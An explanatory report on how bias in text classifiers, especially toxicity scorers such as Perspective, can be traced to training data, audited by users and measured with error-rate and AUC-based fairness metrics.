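# Tracing bias in text classifiers to their training data

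## What a text classifier learns from its data, and a first case

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score for one. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, shops use them to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and websites use them to find abusive comments. Most of these models learn their task from examples that people have labelled, and they can learn more from the examples than the task requires. If most of the comments containing the word "gay" in the training data are insults, the classifier may treat the word as a sign of abuse and flag harmless comments that contain it. A developer who wants to repair such an error needs to find which words set it off and which texts, labels or earlier training tied those words to the category. The search usually starts with misclassified texts and ends, if the developer has the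 resources, with retraining the model on changed data.

### From labelled comments to a score

Much of the research on this subject goes back to one collection of Wikipedia comments. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) extracted 63 million comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia and paid crowd workers to judge a sample of them for personal attacks. At least ten workers judged each sampled comment, and the majority decided the label. In a companion toxicity set, raters marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) reports that 15,362 of the 159,686 comments in the toxicity set (9.6%) are labeled toxic. The base rate of a label is the share of all texts in a data set that carry it.

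A program first splits each comment into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or short runs of characters. In the simplest design, each token has a numerical weight, and the model adds up the weights of a comment's tokens and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Neural networks combine the tokens in more complex ways that can account for order and context, but they produce the same kind of score.

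Training sets the model's weights. The model scores a labelled comment, a loss function measures how far the score is from the label, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Wulczyn and colleagues used a common loss called cross-entropy. For a single comment with a yes-or-no label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A harmless comment with a toxicity score of 0.82 has a loss of −ln(0.18), or 1.71, while the same comment with a score of 0.10 has a loss of 0.11. Relying on any word that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether the word makes a comment abusive or merely tends to appear in abusive comments.

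To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system flags a text. Vasserman's slides on toxicity models, *Conversation—AI*, include the scores that a naively trained model gave three harmless sentences. An announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival scored 0.82, a statement that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a dictionary-style definition of "Muslim" scored 0.46. A website with a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly flag the first sentence, and one with a threshold of 0.4 would flag all three. These errors are false positives, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

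Few classifiers now learn from labelled examples alone. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on labelled examples of the task. Even the early Wikipedia models had a modest form of pretraining, since their code loaded ready-made GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) describes a later toxicity model that its developers built on BERT, a pretrained language network, and then compressed into a smaller model.

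A developer can also skip fine-tuning and prompt a large language model to classify text using a description of the category. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-type networks with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard tests of sentiment and topic. The fine-tuned networks matched or beat the prompted models and were much cheaper and faster. Newer language models have since appeared, but cost remains a reason to fine-tune. This report counts both kinds as text classifiers because both learn from training data, although the user of a prompted model can seldom inspect that data.

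### Bias in the model and unfairness in its use

The standard definition of the problem comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, which Dixon, Li and colleagues wrote in 2017 and presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2018. They note that every model is biased on purpose. A toxicity classifier, for example, is meant to score toxic comments above harmless ones. Unintended bias is a difference in performance that the task does not call for. Under their working definition, a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. An identity term is a word that names a group of people, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "women". The definition concerns what a comment is about, so a developer can apply it without knowing anything about who wrote the comment.

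Dixon and colleagues distinguish this bias from unfairness, by which they mean a harmful effect on people. Suppose a model scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold, whether or not it is toxic. If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, its users will struggle to discuss subjects where the word comes up naturally. Another website might have moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" would then appear sooner, which puts people who wrote without the word at a disadvantage. If that website published all its comments in one batch, the bias might harm no author. Tracing a bias to the training data therefore explains the scores but not their effect on people, which depends on how a website uses them.

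An artifact is a link in the data between a feature of the text and the label that comes from how people gathered the data rather than from the task itself. A trained model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes its prediction. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives an example in which "I hate Justin Timberlake" received a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" received 0.69. Only the name differs, so the model relied on the name, but the scores don't show where that reliance came from. A model can ignore an artifact in its training data, and it can also rely on a word that appears evenly across the labels because it learned the link in pretraining.

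That leaves several places to look for the source of a skew:

- Somebody chose which texts to collect. In the random sample that Wulczyn and colleagues drew, only 0.9% of comments were personal attacks, too few to train on comfortably. They therefore added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, and in that part 16.9% were attacks. By their figures, more than 97% of the attacks in the combined set come from the blocked users' part, so the insults those users favoured weigh heavily in it.
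- Raters attached the labels, and their judgement may differ from that of the wider population. Conversation AI, a research project on online discussion in which Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, took part, notes that developers typically know little about their raters, and that how toxic a comment seems may depend on the rater and the topic together.
- A pretrained model or set of word vectors brings associations from its own, much larger body of text.
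- Training choices decide how much of a skew the model absorbs. One such choice is whether to train on the majority verdict or on the share of raters who saw an attack; the majority verdict erases the difference between a comment that six of ten raters objected to and one that all ten did.
- The threshold turns a difference in scores into a difference in errors, or hides it. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and asked the providers for better guidance on how to set it.

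### The case of "I am a gay man"

In 2017 Jigsaw offered websites a toxicity scorer called Perspective. Jigsaw will shut it down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Fortune (2017) reported allegations that the tool was biased, along with the general explanation that its training data reflected the ugliness of many internet comments. Dixon and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, made that explanation specific enough to test.

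The team started with a problem: early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to plainly harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". One such score shows an error but not its cause, which could be any word or the sentence's short length. The team's code page, Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, suggests comparing the sentence with "I am a tall man". This is close to an identity swap, a test that changes only the identity term, so a large gap between the two scores points to the word "gay".

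Next they counted. Their training set held 127,820 comments, and "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic ones but in only 0.5% of comments overall. Bayes' rule turns these two figures and the base rate into the number that matters for training, the share of comments with the word that are toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576

So about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the base rate. This estimate could be well off because its inputs are heavily rounded, but a direct count confirms it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, found 868 comments with the word in the full set of 159,686, which includes the comments that Dixon's team had held back for testing. Of the 868, 57.4% were toxic, which is about 498 toxic comments and 370 harmless ones.

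A classifier that could detect only whether a comment contains "gay" would reach its lowest loss by giving every comment with the word a score of 0.574 and every other comment 0.094. A real network can also use the rest of the sentence, and could learn that the word is harmless in most settings. Dixon and colleagues argue that too few examples in the data required that distinction, so training produced no error signal to make the network learn it, and the network over-generalised.

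The counts make it plausible that the model learned to treat "gay" as toxic from this data, but they do not prove it. A model may ignore a skewed word when better clues are available, and it may have learned the same association elsewhere. To test this, the researchers changed the data and retrained the model.

For each identity term with a marked imbalance, the team added harmless texts until the toxic share fell to the normal level. This could take many texts. For 498 toxic comments to make up only 9.6% of those with the word, the set would need about 5,190 such comments, or some 4,320 more harmless ones than it had. Harmless comments of this kind were rare on the discussion pages, which had caused the imbalance, so the team took passages from Wikipedia's articles and assumed that they were harmless. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. Across all terms, the team added 4,620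 texts.

The team also had to account for length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. If the team had added only long passages with "gay", the overall toxic share would have looked right, but short comments with the word would have remained mostly toxic. The network could then have learned that the word is harmless in long texts and toxic in short ones, such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues therefore sorted comments into bands by length and brought each term's toxic share to the normal level within each band. The simple sum above ignores length. Fewer additions are enough where the normal toxic share is higher, as it is among short comments.

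An improvement after such a change could also come from the additional training data itself or from the calmer prose of encyclopedia articles. To test for this, the researchers trained a control model on the original comments plus the same amount of extra Wikipedia text: 4,620 article passages of roughly the same lengths as the targeted ones, but chosen at random rather than for their identity terms. Because chance in training makes two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, they trained each version ten times with the same network design.

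They tested all the models on two sets. The general set was 31,866 held-back Wikipedia comments. The other was 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting identity terms into templates such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by the term. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

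| Training data | Mean AUC, general comments | Mean AUC, identity templates |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Plus 4,620 random article texts | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Plus 4,620 harmless texts with identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The differences look tiny, partly because the original model showed little bias on most of the terms in the templates. They are easier to judge as error rates. The control put 5.4% of toxic and harmless template pairs in the wrong order and the repaired model 4.0%, about a quarter fewer. The repaired model's false positive rates for individual terms were also closer together. Their summed distance from the overall rate was 29% lower than in the original model, while in the control it was 5% higher. Random extra text therefore did not reduce the bias, so the researchers can credit the improvement to the targeted texts. The general column also indicates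 that the repair barely reduced performance in ordinary use.

The experiment proves that the balance of toxic and harmless examples controls a good part of the bias. It doesn't quite prove that the original imbalance created all of it, because harmless examples of "gay" would also counteract an association that came from the pretrained word vectors. The results for "bisexual" are a reason to consider that possibility. The word was rarer in toxic comments (0.01%) than in comments overall (0.03%), so its own counts should have led the model to treat it as harmless. Yet Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, found that the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model gave raised scores to harmless sentences with "bisexual". Word vectors tend to place related words close together, so the skew may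 have spread from "gay" to related words, though nobody in this line of work tested that. The experiment also doesn't show whether the imbalance arose from the habits of Wikipedia's users, the extra sampling of blocked users or the raters.

Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar repair without adding any text, which also shows that the improvement doesn't depend on encyclopedia prose. They weighted some comments more heavily in the loss and others less. If length is ignored, a toxic comment with "gay" would get a weight of 0.096/0.574, or 0.17, and a harmless one 0.904/0.426, or 2.12. With those weights, the 868 comments behave like a set in which 9.6% are toxic. In the actual experiment, which took length into account, the gaps in false positive rates on the templates shrank by 35%, somewhat more than with the added texts.

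Results for the public model were more mixed. Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had built with Dixon's method. In the first version, a random toxic sentence about other groups scored higher than a random harmless sentence containing "homosexual" only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In the sixth, it did so 91% of the time. On real comments from online forums, the gain appeared mainly in short comments, and most of the added texts were short. Across comments of all lengths, little changed. Results did not improve for groups for which the team had added no harmless texts, such as Black and Asian people. This pattern is good evidence that the added texts caused the improvements, because an unrelated change between the versions would be unlikely to produce gains that matched the added data so closely.

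These classifiers are now dated, and results for later systems are mixed. In a 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services still frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four prompted language models in September 2026 on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups. When only the group varied, most differences in false positives disappeared. But two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Wang and Song used the models through a commercial interface and could not count words in the training data or retrain the models, so they examined the models' stated reasons. They could compare Hy4 Preview's reasons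 across groups in 30 of the templates where it missed hatred of women. In 22 of these, its reasons described the statement about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group in the same sentence. Such reasons may not match the computation that produced the verdict, and the cause of the gap remains unknown.

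## Collecting errors from users and sorting them

Developers often learn of a skew from the people it affects. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a short lesson for developers, tells the story of Perspective from that side. The toxicity model did well on its test data, and the Jigsaw team took the extra step of auditing the raters' labels for accuracy. Users still found that the model flagged harmless comments containing identity terms. A second audit of the training set found that most comments with terms for race, religion or gender carried a toxic label, and that those labels were correct. The set simply had too few harmless comments with the same words. (The lesson smooths over differences between terms such as "gay" and "bisexual".)

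Neither of the first two checks was likely to catch this. People auditing labels compare each comment with its label, so they don't notice comments that nobody collected. A test set held out from the same collection has the same skew, and comments with any one term are so rare that errors on them barely change overall metrics. In the full Wikipedia set, 370 of roughly 144,300 harmless comments contain "gay". Flagging all of them instead of none would raise a model's overall false positive rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

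Twitter had a similar surprise in 2020 with the program that cropped pictures for previews. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) recounts that when a student posted pictures to show bias in another program, Twitter's previews repeatedly showed only the parts with white faces. The company had already run an internal bias audit. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that investigations started by users have led large technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it.

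A complaint is weak evidence of how common an error is, because nobody knows how many similar comments passed without trouble. People also report only what they can see. Someone whose comment disappears without explanation may never connect this with a classifier's score, and someone who left a site because of abuse the classifier missed is no longer there to report it.

### Audits and bounties

Researchers have tried to make user reports more systematic. For *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel and had 17 people without technical training use it to audit Perspective. Each auditor rates about 20 comments, instead of the thousands usually needed to test a whole system, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel then uses collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films, to predict how the auditor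 would label thousands of other comments, based on individual raters' labels in the training data. The auditor picks a topic, looks at where Perspective's scores differ from these predictions, and selects examples for a report to the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour, according to *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

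The 17 auditors found the problems that experts had already documented and some they had largely overlooked. Perspective flagged too many comments that contained reclaimed slurs or discussed sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault. It also missed veiled forms of hate, which a developer who studied only false positives would not have found.

The overall pattern in such an audit is based on predictions of the auditor's opinions, although the auditor reads the examples before reporting them. The predictions are probably least reliable for an auditor whose views few of the original raters shared, which is a drawback because the tool is meant to bring in new views.

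Auditors also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a writer used it as an insult, while others thought their community shouldn't allow it at all. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found similar differences in a survey of 17,280 people, in which LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A team therefore has to decide whose judgement to treat as correct before it can count errors.

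Later tools added discussion among auditors. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes WeAudit, a platform where everyday users audit image generators by exploring outputs, reporting failures, and discussing and verifying one another's reports. In a field study lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and professionals who work on such systems thought the reports were specific enough to act on.

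Park and colleagues then had 71 people audit a shopping assistant both with and without help from AI agents. With the agents' help, the share of attempts that provoked a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks. But the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. A developer who collects errors this way needs to record which judgements came from a person, or they may mistake the agents' blind spots for the users' opinion.

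Companies have also invited the public to look for faults. In 2021 Twitter ran a "bias bounty" on its image-cropping program, and Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that successful entries came from people with varied backgrounds, some without expertise in machine learning. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes Meta's adoption, for text, of Dynabench, a platform where people search for inputs that a model gets wrong. Participants in both projects were looking for failures, so their findings prove that certain errors exist but give little indication of how often they occur.

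Many people never take part in audits, and the IndieLabel team cites skills, time and resources as barriers. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, adds that companies tend to recruit auditors through crowdwork platforms, and that designers have paid less attention to tools for particular communities. If a group is missing from both the raters and the auditors, a skew against it can go unnoticed for a long time.

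### Turning a complaint into a rate

The complaint "The filter is biased against gay people" is hard to test. A developer could restate it as a claim that, at a threshold of 0.8, the model flags a larger share of harmless comments containing "gay" than of harmless comments without it. This version specifies the texts, the threshold and the comparison, so a test could show that it is false. When the complaints don't suggest a particular word, a developer has to read a sample of errors and look for a pattern.

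The sample should be drawn at random from the texts the classifier processes in use, and it should include correct predictions as well as errors. False positives should be compared with harmless texts that the model did not flag. Published analyses have often skipped this comparison and used small samples. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed ten papers, which examined between 50 and 200 errors each, about 86 on average and often less than 5% of the total. If a category makes up 20% of a random sample of 86, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

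A standard formula gives the sample size needed to estimate a share to within five percentage points at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

The 0.5 is the least favourable case, a share of one half. Smaller collections need fewer texts. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled this way from gaming communities on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, taking 384 posts from a community with 122,622 and 201 from one with 419. The work was worth doing by hand because general-purpose toxicity detectors, including Perspective, did markedly worse on these posts than a detector designed for the communities. On Weibo, 40% of the distinct toxic expressions the researchers' model identified involved slang, abbreviations, substitutions or similar variations. A developer's own test set might contain hardly any of these.

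The next step is to write a codebook, a list of categories with a rule and an example for each. For a toxicity classifier's false positives, the categories might include neutral mentions of an identity term, quotations of an insult by someone objecting to it, and friendly swearing. The codebook also needs a category for texts where the model was right and the label was wrong. A comment can belong to more than one category. It helps to draft the codebook on one batch and apply it to another, mixing errors with correct predictions and hiding the model's output so that coders don't look harder for faults in texts they know it got wrong.

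Vague rules can make the sorting unreliable. Wu and colleagues asked ten people with experience of question-answering models to rebuild a seemingly simple category from a published analysis, "imprecise answer boundaries". The participants rated the fidelity of their versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but those versions covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of all the model's errors. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two tokens at either end, while another required a certain degree of overlap with the correct answer. Sorting a toxicity classifier's mistakes involves at least as much judgement, so a rule such as "more than 20 words" is better than "long".

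Two people should therefore code the same texts independently. Raw agreement flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 comments quotes an insult in order to object to it. Both say yes to 30 and no to 50, and they disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying yes to ten of them. They therefore agree on 80%. Each said yes to 40 comments in total, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports values above 0.6 in most subjects for people sorting faults in exam questions with a written protocol. If kappa is low, the coders can discuss their disagreements, tighten the rules and code a fresh batch. A high kappa means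 that they apply the categories alike, but the categories may still be wrong. For example, two coders who never thought of sarcasm can agree perfectly and still miss it.

### Comparing errors with correct predictions

Ranking the categories by error count can be misleading, even once they are stable. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that a feature common to both successes and failures can look like the root cause to someone who reads only the failures. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless comments, and a certain term appears in 200 of those 500, or 40%. Whether that 40% matters depends on how common the term is across all 10,000 comments.

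| | If the term is in 38% of harmless comments | If the term is in 4% of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments with the term | 3,800 | 400 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 (5.3%) | 200 (50%) |
| Harmless comments without the term | 6,200 | 9,600 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 (4.8%) | 300 (3.1%) |

In the first case the two rates differ by less than half a percentage point, which chance could easily produce. In the second, the model flags comments with the term about 16 times as often as the rest. The same comparison works with shares alone:

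false positive rate with the term = overall false positive rate × (term's share of false positives / term's share of harmless texts)

By the same formula, a severe skew can be easy to miss in a sample of errors. Suppose a model has an overall false positive rate of 3% on a collection like the Wikipedia set, where "gay" appears in 0.26% of harmless comments. If the word appears in 5% of the false positives, a sample of 86 will contain about four of them, which a reader could easily pass over. Yet the model would wrongly flag nearly 59% of the harmless comments containing the word. User reports are most useful in such cases because they can point to a rare term, and the developer can then directly sample texts that contain it.

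Counts can also mislead when a developer compares false positives with false negatives. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested a toxicity classifier on 4,000 comments from news websites, of which 3,684 were harmless and 316 toxic. They counted 118 false positives and 120 false negatives, which means the model flagged 3.2% of the harmless comments and missed 38% of the toxic ones. Dhara and Sheth took the near-equal counts to mean that the model leaned towards neither over-flagging nor missing abuse. They also described recurring faults, such as flagging politically charged comments because of single words, using examples they had selected as representative. Those examples are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot show how common each fault is.

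### Grouping errors automatically

Reading a few hundred texts is slow and may miss rare faults. Errudite, a tool built by Wu and colleagues, lets a developer define a group as a query and run it over every text, including those the model handled correctly. In their main example, a model finds answers to questions in a passage. Several experts believed that other names distracted it, so that when asked for a person it would pick the wrong one. A query found 192 such errors, 5.7% of the total, which seemed to support them. But the model gave exactly the right answer 79% of the time when the passage contained a possible distractor, compared with 80% for all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item, so distractors hardly raised the error rate.

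Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen name in each of the 192 cases with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of them, still chose the same spot in 23%, and chose another wrong answer in 29%. So distractors caused some of the errors, even though they were poor predictors of where the model would fail.

*iSEA* (2022) points out that a query requires someone to suspect the cause first, and proposes extracting error-prone groups automatically. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) describes PREMISE, a method that searches for combinations of words that separate wrong predictions from correct ones. It looks for the set of patterns that gives the most compact description of the data, which keeps the list short, readable and free of redundancy. However, word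 patterns can miss errors that share a subject or tone but few words.

Clustering can catch some of those. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) presents a method for text classifiers that converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then merges neighbouring texts into groups and keeps the groups with an above-average error rate. One language model describes each of these groups in words, and a second checks which texts fit the description. The first model revises its wording, up to five times, until the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the group and less than 20% of those outside. One group of misclassified news stories included a court ruling on blocking websites and a regulator's claim to authority over internet telephony. The final description of that group was of articles debating legal and regulatory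 issues in technology. The embeddings came from a separate model, so the groups reflect similar meanings and may not match what the classifier responds to.

Some of these groups will have high error rates only by chance. If a classifier gets 10% of texts wrong at random and a program sorts the texts into groups of 20, about a third of the groups will contain three or more errors, which is above average. A language model asked what the texts in such a group have in common will usually find something. The 80/20 rule doesn't prevent this, because in a set of 1,000 texts, a description could fit 17 of the 20 texts in the group and 190 outside it and still pass. Anyone using the description should therefore calculate the error rate over all the texts it fits, preferably in data that wasn't used to find the group.

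Researchers have rarely reported how many groups survive such a check. Menon and Srivastava asked 24 people to judge whether new texts matched a group, and they were right 79.2% of the time when given descriptions and 62.5% when given example texts. This shows that people could apply the descriptions, but not that the classifier made more errors on the new texts that matched. Adding 1,000 artificial examples written from the descriptions raised one news classifier's accuracy from 75.8% to 83.4%. Examples modelled on the misclassified groups without descriptions raised it to 80.7%, so the descriptions account for the smaller part of the gain. Menon and Srivastava also measured accuracy on the same data in which they had found the groups, so the results are probably better than they would be on new texts.

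Later work has tried to filter out groups that arise by chance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes that researchers had no proper measure of a group's coherence unless they had labelled the groups in advance, and proposes one based on how close together the group's members lie in the data. Because some groups reflect noise, *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks them by this kind of closeness and by whether the model makes the same wrong prediction throughout. Such rankings help a developer decide what to read first. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model instead of clustering. The model explains each wrong answer, gives it a short label, and merges the labels into broader categories. The method starts from wrong answers only, so its categories share the weakness of any list of errors that has no correct predictions for comparison.

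*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes the most demanding check so far. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers test whether each pattern is linked to a label in one part of the data and keep those that pass again in another part. They then check whether the classifier still leans towards the linked label on texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Finally, a language model removes the pattern from the text while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure the change in the classifier's prediction.

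They tried this on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a closely related network, relied on only six, though both had trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, the method found no patterns that the model relied on. A pattern can therefore hold up on new data even when a given model doesn't use it.

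Even when a group has a high error rate on fresh texts, the cause is still unclear. Suppose most of the harmless comments in it contain "gay". They may also be short, include swear words, or quote an insult that the writer is objecting to. Different readers would file them under identity terms, quotation or length, and the developer would examine different training data in each case. Swapping the identity term is one way to tell these explanations apart.

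## Testing whether the predictions are skewed

Swapping the identity term in a comment leaves its length, swear words and quotation marks unchanged, so if the score drops, the identity term caused the drop. One pair is not enough to judge the whole classifier, so a developer needs to repeat the swap over hundreds of sentences and also check whether the classifier makes more errors on real comments about the group than on other comments.

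### Fixed wording and real comments

Templates make it easy to change the group a sentence mentions and keep the rest the same. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite for hate speech classifiers, contains 3,728 short English statements with settled labels. The developers made many of them by writing a sentence with a gap and filling it with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Since the other words and the correct label are the same for all seven, only the group can explain a difference in errors.

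Swapping the group named in a sentence is not a reliable test of bias if the sentence stops making sense. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) cites a sentence from a crowd-written test that linked a stereotype about Asian people to the shape of their eyes. Replacing "Asians" with "White people" produces nonsense, which a classifier may score differently for reasons unrelated to bias. Templates are also much simpler than most of what people write, and small rewordings that keep the meaning can change the measured bias considerably.

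The alternative is to sort real comments by the group they mention and compare the error rates. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums for this purpose. Crowd workers read 450,000 of them and marked which genders, religions, ethnicities and other identities each one mentioned. Human readers can catch a comment about same-sex marriage even if it contains no listed identity term. But comments about different groups also differ in subject, length and tone, and any of these differences could produce a gap in error rates.

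The two tests can give different results. On templates, Perspective almost never scored a harmless sentence with "black" above a toxic sentence about others. On real comments, scores for comments about Black people were among the most skewed towards toxicity. Borkan and colleagues found larger gaps on real comments in general, although the groups with the worst results on templates also tended to have poor results on real comments. Swapping terms gives better evidence that a term changes the score, but how many errors users will meet is better estimated from real comments.

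### Measuring the gap

The summed distance that Dixon and colleagues used to compare their models has a name, the equality difference. For false positives and false negatives it is:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

false negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the rates over the whole test set, FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates for texts containing the term t, and the sum runs over all the terms. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 5%, and the rates are 20% for "gay", 6% for "Muslim" and 2% for "Christian". The sum for false positives is 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.03, or 0.19. Equal rates would give zero. The sum grows as a developer adds terms, and it counts a rate below the overall rate the same as one above it, so readers also need to see the individual rates.

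Both formulas depend on a threshold. Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that don't, so they used AUC, the probability that a random toxic text outscores a random harmless one. They split the test set into comments about a group and all other comments, the "background", and calculated three versions:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments about the group. A low value means the model has trouble telling them apart.
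- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments about the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high, which leads to false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic comments about the group. A low value means that toxic comments about the group score too low, which leads to false negatives.

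In this invented example, every comment about the group scores 0.25 higher than its counterpart in the background:

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 |
| About the group | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 |

Within the group, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1.0. The BNSP AUC is also 1.0. Three of the twelve pairs compared for the BPSN AUC are in the wrong order. The group's harmless comment at 0.55 scores higher than the toxic comment from outside the group at 0.50, and its harmless comment at 0.65 scores higher than the outside toxic comments at 0.50 and 0.60. The BPSN AUC is therefore 9/12, or 0.75. The ordinary AUC over all fourteen comments would be 0.94, which looks good.

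These measures don't depend on how common toxic comments are in each group, because each side of a comparison contains only one label. This is useful with real data, where those rates can differ. In the collection by Borkan and colleagues, 28.4% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments.

A smaller shift can escape all three. If the group's scores were only 0.05 higher, every AUC in the example would be 1.0. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label:

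average equality gap = P(group comment scores higher than background comment) − ½

It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means no shift. For the harmless comments above it is 15/16 − 1/2, or 0.44. With the smaller shift it is still 0.125. Between Perspective's first and sixth toxicity models, the BPSN AUC for "bisexual" on templates rose from 0.97 to 0.99, while the gap for harmless sentences grew from 0.35 to 0.41. The harmless sentences' scores had shifted further upwards without outranking toxic sentences more often. This shift could still matter to a website that uses the scores to decide what moderators read first. None of these measures detects when a group's scores are only more spread out around the same average, as long as the scores of toxic and harmless comments don't overlap.

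### Why the threshold matters

The same fourteen scores give very different pictures of the classifier, depending on where a website sets its threshold. Here it flags every comment that scores at or above the threshold:

| Threshold | Harmless flagged, background | Harmless flagged, group | Toxic missed, background | Toxic missed, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
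| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the gap in false positives is gone, but the upward shift remains and now appears as a gap in false negatives. A developer who tests only false positives at that threshold would wrongly conclude that the classifier treats the groups alike.

Averages over all thresholds can also hide errors at the threshold a website actually uses. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned a small language network on comments from the collection by Borkan and colleagues, then trained a second version that gave comments from rare groups more weight. The BPSN AUC for comments mentioning gay or lesbian people rose from 0.801 to 0.917, but the share of harmless comments in this group that scored above 0.9 rose from zero to 6.4%. A website that automatically deletes everything above 0.9 would have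 deleted more of these harmless comments with the apparently fairer model. The group had only 129 comments in the test set, so 6.4% means fewer than ten comments, but the share also rose for comments about Muslims (0.5% to 5.4%) and white people (0.5% to 10.4%).

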